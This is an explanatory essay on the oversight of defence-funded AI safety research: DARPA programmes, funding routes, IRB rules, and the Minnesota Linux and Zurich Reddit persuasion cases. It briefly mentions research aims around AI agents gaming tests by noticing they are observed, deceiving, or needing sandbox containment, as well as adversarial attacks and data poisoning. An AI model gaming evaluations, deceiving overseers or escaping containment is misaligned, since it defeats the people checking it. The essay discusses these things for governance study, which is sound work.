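# Ethics review, public disclosure and funder withdrawal as checks on defence-funded AI safety research

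## What AI safety work does defence money pay for, and how does it reach universities and companies?

Defence-funded AI safety research is work that a defence ministry or one of its agencies pays for, directly or through a contractor, on the reliability, interpretability, alignment, robustness or evaluation of AI systems. Interpretability means finding out why a model behaves as it does. Alignment means getting it to pursue what people intend, and robustness means keeping it working when conditions change or someone attacks it. In the United States the money comes from the Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. Much of it passes through DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research. Universities, small contracting firms and AI companies do the work, which ranges from proving theorems to trying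 to break the vision system of a military vehicle.

Academia has three customary checks on research that someone might object to. An ethics board can review it, the parties can disclose who paid and on what terms, and a funder or researcher can withdraw. Whether any of these checks can govern defence-funded safety work depends first on who signs the agreement and which university office reads it.

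### Why a military wants predictable AI

The fullest public account of what the DoD wants from this research is the agenda for AI Forge, a programme that DARPA launched in June 2026 with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds much of American university science. The agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that national security needs AI for situations where mistakes kill people, where systems act faster than people can supervise them, and where officials must certify systems before use. Work on such problems brings in no quick revenue, so companies neglect it. Marge (2026), the DARPA official who manages the programme, claimed in *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk to dialogue researchers, that the market "will not solve this organically". This is more plausible for military certification than for interpretability, which the large AI companies have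 studied for years with their own money.

Much of the agenda could have come from a civilian safety group. DARPA wants researchers to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation. It wants tests that an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) cannot game by noticing that it is being tested. It also wants red-teaming, deliberate attacks by friendly testers, to look for deception and drifting goals. One challenge is to build a sandbox, a sealed environment, for an agent that may not be trustworthy. Some people in the alignment field welcome the programme because of this overlap. Those who reposted Marge's letter, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), on a forum for alignment researchers called it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

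Armed forces also plausibly want AI safety research for their own purposes, since they have at least as much reason as anyone to avoid weapons that pursue their own goals. AE Studio, the contractor that runs a smaller DARPA project described below, argued to alignment researchers that no armed force can field a system that has hidden objectives or behaves differently when conditions depart from its training.

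But the aims of defence funders and civilian safety researchers differ in several ways. DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and the human here is the operator. By that definition alone, a system that carried out an unlawful strike as its operator intended would be under control. Civilian safety researchers usually want the operator to stay in charge too, but many also consider misuse by the operator a danger, which DARPA's definition does not easily cover.

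DARPA also asks for containment that does not reduce mission effectiveness, and for interventions that correct an agent without interrupting fast operations. Civilian developers make similar trade-offs between safety and revenue. The difference is clearest in continual learning, where a deployed system keeps changing as new data arrive. An adversary can poison those data, and DARPA describes the resulting vulnerabilities as profound, but it starts from the position that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to secure the capability. It therefore treats the question of whether anyone should field such systems yet as settled.

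The techniques themselves can also be used outside the military. A sandbox that contains an agent in a command post will also contain one in a hospital, and DARPA says that its work on control should provide a basis for keeping meaningful human control over more capable systems later. The military purpose lies mostly in the choice of problems and in what happens to the results, so a reviewer who looks at one project alone may well see only computer science and miss that purpose.

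### Four programmes

**AICRAFT** (Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent) is the smallest of these projects. DARPA funds it as a "seedling", an exploratory project that can lead to something larger, and AE Studio, which supplies machine-learning engineers, runs it. It is based on the view that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, while the United States has far more general AI engineers than alignment specialists. AE Studio therefore offered to pair six researchers with managed engineering teams, each for a two-week pilot, and took applications until 27 March 2026.

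The researcher contributes an idea and about four hours of time, and receives a $1,000 stipend. AE Studio provides more than sixty hours of its engineers' work, cloud computing and paid access to leading models. The researcher gets a final report, and AE Studio may recommend promising pilots to DARPA for a further three months. AE Studio also chose the participants. It declined to be very concrete about what it was looking for, but said it favoured ideas that would otherwise go untested because an employer or the usual funders would not back them.

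**AI Forge** grew out of a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models) met chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. According to NSF, the participants agreed on core problems, which NSF and DARPA then published as fifteen research challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. A third government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works closely with them. University teams do the research in "Project Ventures" of up to a year. DARPA's request for information to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), puts the price of a venture at $750,000 to $3 million or higher.

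DARPA's AI Forge funding reaches universities through subcontracts with Riverside Research, which describes itself as a national security nonprofit serving the DoD and the intelligence community (Riverside Research, 2026). Riverside issues the call, passes submissions to a governing council and negotiates a subcontract with each winner, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online forum. DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it. In Marge's diagram of the programme, AI companies supply computing power and credits for their models, and receive benefits that include intellectual property, early software releases and a pool of talent. On its programme page, *AI Forge*, DARPA also offers the companies a way to gain national security credibility and help shape the tools that will verify the next generation of AI.

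The terms for academics are fairly open about sharing results but strict about who can take part. GovSignals lists a first-cycle budget cap of $1.5 million, excluding computing costs, and a preference for permissive open-source licences, which let anyone reuse the software. All work must qualify as fundamental research, the US policy category for research whose results are ordinarily published and which is therefore free of access and dissemination controls. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project. Permanent residents and all other foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage, and permanent residents must also file a separate justification and upload two identity documents.

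AI Forge has an agenda and a large membership, but no public research yet by which to judge it. Nearly 130 universities answered the request for information, which DARPA presents as proof of nationwide demand. By late August the first cycle had closed to applications, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, and the forum listed 129 participating institutions, no active ventures and no published outcomes. Those institutions have expressed interest, which does not mean they have taken money. In late October DARPA's programme page still described the forum in the future tense and named no winning team. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* has since listed a second set of challenges, with nine items instead of fifteen and a fourth heading, AI assurance, which covers whether trust in a system remains justified as conditions change. Two of the new items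 also concern civilian safety researchers: control of AI systems that do research autonomously, and verification of scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise.

DARPA's **SABER** programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for attacks on military AI systems to test their security. Academic researchers have published many ways to fool an AI system, such as corrupting its training data or placing a printed pattern where its camera will see it, but militaries know much less about which of these work against real equipment in the field. SABER aims to build a red team that others can copy, with the tools and skills to test AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft under operational conditions. This is safety work in the same sense as a crash test. It also unavoidably produces a list of ways to defeat an American system, which no team should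 be expected to publish freely.

**ASIMOV**, or Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, is the only one of the four programmes that is about ethics. DARPA pays for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. Contractors generate many variations of a scenario and examine how the difficulty changes with factors such as the presence of civilians or the wording of a commander's intent. The programme does not pay anyone to build the autonomous systems themselves. In late 2024 DARPA gave contracts to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales in Australia. The benchmarks use the military's own values as their standard. A high score would therefore mean that a system behaves as the DoD's principles require, but it would not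 establish whether those principles are right or whether anyone should use the system at all.

Defence funding extends well beyond these four. The DoD has funded university teams for decades through its Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards* reports that the programme chose twenty teams from 451 initial papers for fiscal 2026, with awards averaging $7.5 million each over five years. Ventsias (2026), *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes one of these awards, made to a team led from Rutgers University that wants to combine machine learning with logical rules so that AI systems draw more reliable conclusions. Up to $1.4 million of the award goes to the University of Maryland. Soheil Feizi, the Maryland computer scientist on that team, also belongs to a team with New York University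 that holds a $1.8 million DARPA award for benchmarks of language-model robustness, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Much defence-funded safety research is probably ordinary university computer science like this, announced openly and willingly.

### The legal forms the money takes

Government agencies fund work through several kinds of agreement, each with its own rules. A grant supports research for a public purpose, and the agency expects little involvement in the day-to-day work. A cooperative agreement is similar, but the agency expects to take part. A contract buys goods or services for the government's own use, under procurement regulations that run to thousands of pages. An other transaction agreement falls outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the two sides can negotiate many terms from scratch, including who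 owns inventions. The DoD often uses these agreements for prototypes. A subaward is money that the holder of any of these agreements passes to another organisation or person for part of the work. The holder usually has to pass on some of the government's conditions too, through what lawyers call flow-down clauses.

The agency often chooses the type of award. DARPA lists the types it may use in the overview of a call, as in *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), so a university can be partway through an application before it knows which rules will apply.

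The DoD sorts research money by purpose. Category 6.1, basic research, pays for work to gain knowledge without a specific application in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, pays for work towards a recognised military need. Category 6.3, advanced technology development, pays for building components and prototypes and testing them in the field or in simulation. The multidisciplinary awards fall under 6.1. Defenders of AICRAFT also place it in 6.1 and compare it to an NSF grant, although critics doubt that the category indicates much about how the research will eventually be used.

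A budget category does not determine the legal form of the agreement, and neither alone determines who may publish. For example, a company can do 6.1 research under a contract, and a professor can do it as a paid consultant. The table shows the usual arrangement for each route, but individual agreements vary, especially other transaction agreements.

| Route | Who signs | Which university office sees the paper | Who may publish |
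|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a university (the multidisciplinary awards) | The university and the DoD agency | The sponsored-programmes office, which negotiates outside research money | The researchers, ordinarily without asking |
| Contract with a company (the usual form in SABER and ASIMOV) | The company and a DoD contracting officer | None, unless a university holds a contract or subaward of its own | The company, with the contracting officer's approval unless the DoD has classed the work as fundamental research |
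| Other transaction agreement | The recipient and a DoD agreements officer | The sponsored-programmes office, if the recipient is a university | Whoever the negotiated terms allow |
| Subaward to a university (AI Forge) | The university and Riverside Research | The office of the vice president for research or the provost, then sponsored programmes | The researchers, since the work must qualify as fundamental research |
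| Agreement with an individual (AICRAFT) | The academic and AE Studio | The office that handles outside activities, or a head of department, or nobody | Depends on the agreement |

AI Forge involves senior university administrators early. DARPA accepted one response per institution to its request for information, and the vice president for research, the provost or someone of similar rank had to authorise it. DARPA refused to read submissions from individual professors. Teams that later apply for money need a letter of endorsement from the university administration, and each university can submit only one abstract per cycle.

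A senior signature is some evidence that the institution knows what it is doing, but weaker evidence that anybody has weighed the military use of the work. The University of Colorado Boulder's Research & Innovation Office gathered material for the response. According to CU Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), the office asked staff for their role, their research area and up to 250 words each on achievements and facilities. It invited them to mention collaborations with the defence industry under achievements, but provided no field for objections or likely uses. An office preparing a bid has no particular reason to include one, and other parts of a university may raise such matters later.

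The timetable leaves little time for later review, however. DARPA asked each university whether it had ever completed a subcontract with government flow-down clauses within 30 days of selection. A university that had not was asked to explain which terms "typically trigger extensive review", and DARPA gave intellectual property and publication restrictions as examples. DARPA also asked whether the university could handle classified research and controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by the government. These are normal questions from a sponsor in a hurry, but the review that DARPA would like to shorten is when a university finds out what it is agreeing to. A faculty committee that meets once a month might see a subcontract only once in 30 days.

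### One pilot, from DARPA to an academic

AICRAFT's route is simpler. DARPA has already given its money to AE Studio. Suppose a computer science professor has an idea for making language models easier to correct but no student free to try it. She fills in an application that takes less than ten minutes and centres on a 500-word abstract. AE Studio reads it, holds a short call and offers her a place.

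She then signs a subcontractor agreement with AE Studio. During the two-week pilot she attends a planning session, answers messages and watches a demonstration at the end of each week, while the engineers write the code and run the experiments. At the end she has her report and $1,000. If the results are good, AE Studio may propose to DARPA continuing the work for three months. One reader of the call for applications asked who would own the code and data, and what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing. The professor's answers are in the agreement she signed, which she may be the only person at her university to have read.

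AE Studio told academics that most institutions have straightforward consulting procedures, and that the time involved typically falls within their rules on outside activity. It gave the time there as one hour a week, and elsewhere as two. It is very likely right about the time, since many American universities let professors spend about one working day a week on outside work, which is much more than either figure.

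Those rules mostly concern whether outside work takes too much of a professor's time and whether it conflicts with her duties or financial interests. If she takes part as a private consultant, the sponsored-programmes office has no award to negotiate, so nobody there checks the agreement for limits on publication, claims on her earlier work or restrictions on foreign colleagues. Staff who handle export controls, the laws on sending sensitive technology or knowledge abroad, often learn of projects from the sponsored-programmes office, which in this case has no project to report. The project will not appear in the university's list of research awards. An institutional review board, which must approve research on human subjects before it starts, may not hear of it either, although a pilot that only runs tests on a language model might give the board nothing to review.

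The university may not learn that defence money is involved. If she has to state on the disclosure form who is paying, the accurate answer is AE Studio. She would name DARPA only if she also had to state where AE Studio's money comes from, or if she volunteered it.

Some universities require approval for any consulting, however short, and some would insist on signing the agreement themselves, in which case the research office would see it. AE Studio has been open about DARPA's role, naming the agency in the title of its public call. The stakes in a single pilot are also low, because the professor involves no students and uses no university laboratory. Full review of every four-hour consultancy would leave a university's reviewers little time for other work.

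The worry is better founded if the arrangement grows, as its organisers hope. AE Studio presents the pilots as a test that, if successful, could persuade the government to invest far more in alignment research. During the three-month extension, the professor would work about 26 hours at two hours a week, still well within a one-day-a-week allowance, while the engineers would work several hundred at the pilot's pace. The arrangement is designed to get as much research as possible from each hour of an academic's time, and the outside-activity rule counts only the academic's hours.

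## What does a university review board have to examine in a defence-funded AI study?

An institutional review board (IRB) has authority only over research on human subjects. It may have to examine a defence-funded study in which volunteers chat with a harmless model, but it has no authority over a project that makes a targeting system more accurate if nobody takes part as a subject. Within its remit, the board has much more power than the office that approves a professor's consulting, because it can forbid a study and a federal agency may not fund the research until the board has approved it.

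The focus on human subjects goes back to the medical scandals that shaped the American rules. *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects*, a report by the American Association of University Professors, describes one in which researchers used poor, elderly hospital patients without their consent. Three physicians objected, and the hospital's research committee never reviewed the work.

### Four questions

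Boards apply the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies have adopted in almost the same words. Lawyers usually cite the health department's version, 45 CFR 46. The DoD's version is 32 CFR 219, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). Applying it means asking whether an activity is research, whether it involves a human subject, whether it is exempt and, if not, whether it meets the criteria for approval.

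Research means a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. An evaluation of a language model would usually qualify if the evaluators meant other people to learn from it. If a contractor is only checking its own software before delivery, the work may fall outside the definition. The definition excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of defence, intelligence and other national security missions, and each agency determines which activities those are.

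On paper, the DoD cannot use this exclusion whenever it likes. DoD Instruction 3216.02, the department's policy on human research, limits it to activities that serve solely to give the armed forces information they need to deter war and protect the country, and the head of a DoD component or another authorised official must approve them. The Air Force is stricter. In the Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), which reprints the instruction with additions, it takes the position that research on human subjects aims at generalisable knowledge and so is never *solely* support for the mission. Other parts of the DoD do not have to read the exclusion this way.

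A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Because the information must be about the person, people can help with a study without being its subjects. For example, twenty people hired to attack a model are staff if the researchers record only which attacks succeed. They probably become subjects if the researchers instead compare how well novices and experts attack, because that is information about the attackers.

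Some research on human subjects is exempt from most of the rule. Surveys are exempt if the investigator records the answers without identifying anyone, or if disclosure could not reasonably damage the respondents. "Benign behavioral interventions", such as asking people to play an online game, can also be exempt if they are brief, harmless and painless and the subjects are consenting adults. Another exemption covers research by or for a federal agency on information that the government collected for another purpose, as long as the data stay under federal privacy rules. A contractor that trained a model on the DoD's personnel records might therefore not need a board's approval.

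If no exemption applies, the board has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that those risks are reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the expected knowledge. It also checks that the researchers will select subjects fairly, obtain their informed consent and keep their data safe. Under the Common Rule, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks.

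The regulation gives no reason for this clause and only one example, the effects of research on public policy. The example suggests a sensible purpose, to stop a board from blocking a study because its findings might embarrass someone or help a cause the members dislike. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research*, an article on studies of toxic exposure, cites the clause and argues for limiting a state health department's part in the review, because the department may have a stake in a study whose results would put pressure on it to act.

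Under the clause, a board reviewing a military AI study can count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour, but should not count harm from using that knowledge against it. Suppose volunteers walk past a camera so that a drone can learn to recognise people by their gait. The board can give credit for an advance in computer vision, and it will ask whether the volunteers consented and who will hold the footage, but it should not consider what the drone will do when it recognises someone.

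Giving a study credit for the knowledge it may produce is also not a test of public benefit. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* notes, in discussing medical research, that federal advisory bodies have recommended such a test but regulators have never added one to the Common Rule. A board therefore does not have to ask whether the public will benefit from a military AI study, just as it does not have to ask whether the public will be harmed.

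### What the DoD adds

The DoD also reviews the human-subjects research it funds. According to DARPA's *Human Subjects and Animal Subjects Research*, a local IRB has to approve the study first, and then a human research protection office within the DoD has to approve it. Researchers cannot spend DARPA's money on the human-subjects part of the work until both have approved it. The rule covers every budget category, including basic research (6.1), as well as secret research and research abroad.

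The second review mostly concerns compliance. DoD officials check the research plan, the IRB's decision and the institution's written promise to follow the Common Rule against the department's own policies. Some of those policies protect subjects better than the Common Rule does. For example, an IRB can ordinarily waive informed consent under certain conditions, but federal law requires consent in advance if the DoD is paying for research on an "experimental subject", which roughly means a person on whom researchers are testing the effect of something. The department can waive this requirement only if the research may directly benefit the subject and is meant to help develop a medical product the department needs.

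The Air Force has gone further on AI. It now requires a scientific merit review even for exempt studies, and any human-subject study it conducts or supports that involves AI tools must comply with the DoD's ethical principles for AI. Those principles, adopted in 2020, call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Researchers must describe how they will meet each one, and any required merit review must include a written record of whether they have done so appropriately.

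Of these rules, this one comes closest to an ethics review of the AI itself, but it still applies only to research with human subjects. An Air Force project that tested an autonomous weapon against simulated targets, without human subjects, would not trigger it.

The DoD can also intervene after work has begun. A standard contract clause, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009), allows DoD staff and advisers to inspect a contractor's research on people. The department may prohibit research that "presents unacceptable hazards" or breaks its procedures. The clause covers only research involving human subjects, although "hazards" could be read to include dangers to people outside the study. The department that judges the hazard is also the customer, so it has good reason to avoid injuring volunteers but less reason to stop a project on the grounds that its results would be militarily useful.

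Several bodies can therefore stop a study, each on different grounds:

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The IRB | Approve a study, demand changes or reject it, and withdraw approval if researchers break its conditions | Covers only research on human subjects, and should ignore long-range effects |
| University officials | Reject a study that the IRB has approved | Cannot approve a study within the rule that the IRB has not approved |
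| The DoD component's human research protection official | Withhold approval, and overrule a contractor's claim that a study is exempt | Judges compliance with the rules on human research |
| The DoD contracting officer | Order a contractor to stop work, and suspend payment | Acts when the contractor breaks the clause on human subjects |
| The DoD Office for Human Research Protections | Halt studies across the department, and take the final decision on classified human research | Covers only human research |

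The head of an agency can also waive the Common Rule for particular research. The agency normally has to give public notice of the waiver, and the procedures used instead must still follow the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

### Whether the rules bind companies

Companies that hold DoD awards have to follow the same rules as universities, because the Common Rule defines an institution as any public or private entity. A company without its own review board can rely on an outside one if the two organisations document the arrangement. DFARS's *Additional contract clauses*, part of the DoD's supplement to the federal procurement rules, requires the human-subjects clause in any DoD contract that includes or may include research involving human subjects, even if the research is exempt. The contractor must put the substance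 of the clause into the relevant subcontracts.

This partly closes the gap left by AICRAFT's use of academics as private consultants. If a pilot asked volunteers to argue with a model and measured whether they changed their minds, AE Studio would need approval, or acceptance of an exemption, before starting, even if the professor's university did not know about the project.

The Common Rule applies to federally funded research on human subjects, so a company that runs the same experiment with its own revenue generally isn't covered unless another law applies. Universities often choose to review research that the rule doesn't cover. By an older AAUP count, about 75 percent of the largest American research institutions had extended IRB review to all their research on human subjects, whoever paid for it. Companies can also choose to do this.

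### Three invented studies

A university team uses DARPA money to find ways of fooling a vision system that helps an armoured vehicle choose its targets. The team uses synthetic images and printed patterns, and nobody takes part except the researchers. The work counts as research because the team wants to learn which kinds of attack succeed in general. But it collects no information about living people, so it does not involve human subjects and the board has no further authority over it.

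The answer would be the same if the team were building the targeting system instead of attacking it. It could change if the test images came from private places, such as people's homes, and showed people the researchers could identify. It would certainly change if the team decided to observe how soldiers operating the vehicle reacted to an attack. The team would then have to go to the IRB before involving the soldiers, and the DoD would also have to approve the change.

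*Helping novices do something dangerous.* Researchers want to know whether a language model can help people with no training in biology grow a dangerous virus. They recruit sixty volunteers, let half use the model, and ask everyone to carry out laboratory steps on a harmless substitute. This is clearly research on human subjects, because the experimenters control who can use the model and measure how well the volunteers do.

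Laboratory work would be unlikely to qualify as a benign behavioural intervention, so the study probably needs full approval. The board would examine whether the laboratory is safe, what the volunteers know before they agree, whether they can leave the study, and who can see their results. The DoD would also review the study. Its ban on testing chemical and biological agents on people would probably not apply, since the study does not expose the volunteers to any.

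It is harder to say whether the board should consider what volunteers, or readers of the published paper, might later do with the knowledge. Misuse by readers looks like a long-range effect of applying the results, which the board should ignore. Misuse by a volunteer is a less clear case, because the danger would come from taking part in the experiment. The approval criteria refer to risks to subjects, although the Common Rule also requires boards to have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that endanger "subjects or others". A careful board would probably ask about screening the volunteers, but it would have less justification for rejecting the study because the finding itself was dangerous.

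If the researchers replaced the laboratory with a written planning exercise, in which volunteers spent an afternoon describing how they would do the work, the study might become exempt. The exercise could well be brief, harmless and painless for the volunteers, even if a good answer would be more useful to an attacker than anything they did with the harmless substitute.

Suppose a contractor asks 200 military officers which imagined strikes they would approve, and uses their answers to build a benchmark for autonomous weapons. DARPA's ASIMOV programme similarly measures AI against military values. The officers are research subjects because the survey collects information about their moral views.

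The survey would still very likely be exempt if it were anonymous. If it recorded names, an officer who admitted that he would refuse a lawful order might damage his career, so an IRB would have to do a limited review to check that the contractor protected his privacy. The DoD's human research official would also have to accept any claim of exemption before the survey began. The department has extra safeguards for its own personnel, who may find it hard to refuse a request that seems to come from their superiors.

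The main moral question about the benchmark is whether a weapon's ethics should come from 200 officers, and none of these reviewers would have to ask it. The question concerns the people the weapon might kill, none of whom took the survey. The attack on the targeting system is the project closest to a weapon in use, but it gets no IRB review. The study of novices gets the most review because it puts volunteers in a laboratory.

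### Two tests of boards in computing

Boards can misjudge computing research even when the issue is harm to people. The two best-known recent cases were not defence projects, but both show how much depends on whether a board considers anyone a research subject and what legal force a committee's view has.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they emailed the volunteers who maintain it small changes that looked helpful but would have introduced a flaw. They said they warned the maintainers before anyone could merge the faulty code.

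Wu and Lu did not ask the IRB beforehand. In a public clarification that December, they said they had not thought of the work as human research and had gone to the board only after people who had seen the paper's abstract raised concerns. The board decided that it was not human research. The researchers argued that they had studied a process of checking code, not the individuals who did the checking. This argument has some support in the Common Rule's definition, which requires information *about* a person. Yet the researchers had communicated with the maintainers and deceived them to see what they would accept, which is close to what the rule calls interaction with a subject.

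The board could have required changes to the study or rejected it if it had seen the plan in time and found that it involved human subjects. Once the board decided that it did not, it had no further authority. The AAUP had cited Minnesota's IRB policy as typical of universities that review all research on human subjects, not only the research the government requires them to review. Even that policy did not cover a study that the board decided had no human subjects.

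The Linux developers imposed the consequences. In April 2021, after another researcher in the group submitted more faulty changes, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. The computer science department suspended the line of research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The group said that an automated tool had produced the later changes and that they were not part of the earlier experiment, but by then the maintainers had little reason to believe it. The maintainers had to check hundreds of past contributions, most of which were sound.

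Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue with them. An ethics committee saw the plan beforehand. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments without telling the users. Some of their accounts claimed invented identities, including that of a rape victim. For some comments, they also used AI to guess personal details about the user, such as age and political views, and fitted the argument to them.

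The faculty's ethics committee told the researchers that the study was exceptionally challenging. According to the university, the committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's own rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. But the university said the committee's advice was not legally binding. The forum's moderators, who made the experiment public in April 2025, said the researchers had also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

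After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such studies more strictly. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee had identified the central problems a year earlier but had no power to make the researchers fix them.

If the DoD had funded the Zurich study, its rules would very likely have stopped it. Those rules cover research abroad, the study's deception would have ruled out the exemption for benign interventions, and the law on experimental subjects would have required consent in advance. A civilian board under the Common Rule could have considered waiving consent. So the DoD can be stricter than a civilian funder about deceiving participants. But the same persuasion experiment could go ahead with consenting volunteers, and no IRB would have to consider whether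 the DoD might use the results for propaganda.

### The case for keeping boards narrow

One objection to having IRBs take on these wider questions is that their members are not equipped to answer them. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. It can invite experts to advise it, but they cannot vote. A psychologist, a doctor and a lawyer may be very good at spotting a misleading consent form, but they have no particular ability to predict whether a more reliable vision system will lead to fewer civilian deaths or just to more strikes.

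Biology has faced a similar problem. In May 2025 an executive order directed the government to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that can make pathogens or toxins more harmful, until it had a new policy. Grant holders had to identify such work themselves, partly by judging whether its results could cause "significant societal consequences". *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* points out that university biosafety committees knew how to recognise the relevant experimental outcomes, but earlier policies for institutions had not included this wider criterion. Those committees already specialised in biological hazards. Most IRBs would have less relevant experience for assessing military strategy, though they could gain it.

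Academic freedom is a stronger reason for caution. If a board can reject research because of its distant consequences, its members can also use that power to block research because they dislike its politics. A board that distrusted the armed forces might block a study of why soldiers trust faulty AI, even though the findings could save civilians. Another might protect the armed forces by blocking a survey of officers who oppose autonomous weapons. Under the long-range clause, both boards should leave such considerations out of the risks they weigh.

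Boards already exceed their remit at times. *Environmental health and justice and the right to research* criticises an Alaskan board that questioned the "scientific value" of a project to test breast milk for chemicals, even though federal environmental health scientists and a private foundation had supported it. The article takes the project's side, and whether the board overstepped is debatable, because boards do have to weigh the importance of the expected knowledge. But the harm the article describes is real, because reviewers who think a question is not worth asking can prevent Native communities from getting an answer about their own health.

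Forecasting military consequences would also slow review. A study that needs full IRB review already has to wait for a meeting at which most members are present, and a DoD-funded one then has to wait for the department. If every project had to wait for a forecast too, researchers might end up testing models that their makers had already replaced. Expedited review by a single member is faster for low-risk studies, but that member cannot reject a study and has to send doubtful cases to the full board.

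These are good reasons not to give IRBs the military question, but much weaker reasons for a university not to consider it at all. The Common Rule does not prevent a university from doing so. University officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, and they need not limit themselves to the IRB's criteria. The rule does not restrict the university's judgement at all on projects without human subjects, such as the attack on the targeting system.

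## Can a wider ethics review judge the military consequences of research?

An IRB should not consider the long-range effects of research, so a university that wants them considered needs another body and a way to make researchers engage with it. In 2020, Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), a faculty panel that asks how a project might harm society. Applicants for certain Stanford grants must complete the review before they receive any money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues presented the idea in *Ethics and society review* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2021). The panel treats military use as one possible harm among many. Some universities in Japan and Belgium review projects specifically because they may be military, and the European Union screens all research funded through its defence fund.

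### How Stanford tied a review to its own grants

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds the university's researchers through grant competitions. In a one-year pilot that began in spring 2020, it asked applicants to add a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they planned to reduce them.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the pilot, described the procedure. Researchers first set out the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design follows them. The founders added this second part because early applicants had named a danger and spent the rest of the statement arguing that it was unlikely.

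HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field as the project and one from a different field. Each reader scores their concern from 1 to 5 and writes comments, and the researchers see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams have to reply. Its chairs then talk to those teams, and once the chairs think a team's plan is adequate, they recommend that HAI release the money. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review gives the usual time for this exchange as one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding, but its founders see this as a last resort, and HAI kept the final decision.

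Panels mostly asked for specific changes and promises. For example, one team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked what would stop schools from using them to replace teachers, and the team committed to a design that assumes a teacher is in the room. Another team was developing a way to sense stress at work. The team had noted that repressive governments and employers might use the technology to watch people, but had said only that it would take privacy seriously. After talking to one of the chairs, the team promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

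One proposal that directly addressed military use was a plan to train models on remote-sensing data, such as satellite images, for environmental purposes. The researchers acknowledged that armed forces and intelligence agencies in authoritarian states might use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. They also promised to work only on sustainability. The panel pointed out that identifying a risk does not prevent it, and suggested that the team find out how much monitoring people in each area already faced. It supported the project without requiring a reply.

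Researchers' promise to work only on sustainability doesn't bind an army that later obtains their model. The discussion Bernstein and colleagues described was also about other countries' armed forces. A panel reviewing a DoD award would have to ask about the government funding the research, a more awkward question that Stanford's form doesn't specifically include.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41. The founders surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants, and 23 of the 35 answered. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design, though with so few answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent. Everyone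 who answered had also won the panel's support, and a few researchers told interviewers that they had applied partly because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how researchers thought about ethics beforehand.

The review has since grown, and by November 2024 the panel had considered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter from the review's organisers to the NSF. The organisers classify the risks that come up in each project. Deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent of HAI's projects, second only to bias, at 80 percent. So academics from many fields can recognise that somebody might misuse a technology. The letter does not report how many promises researchers kept or how many harms the review prevented, although researchers are supposed to account for their plans in annual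 reports.

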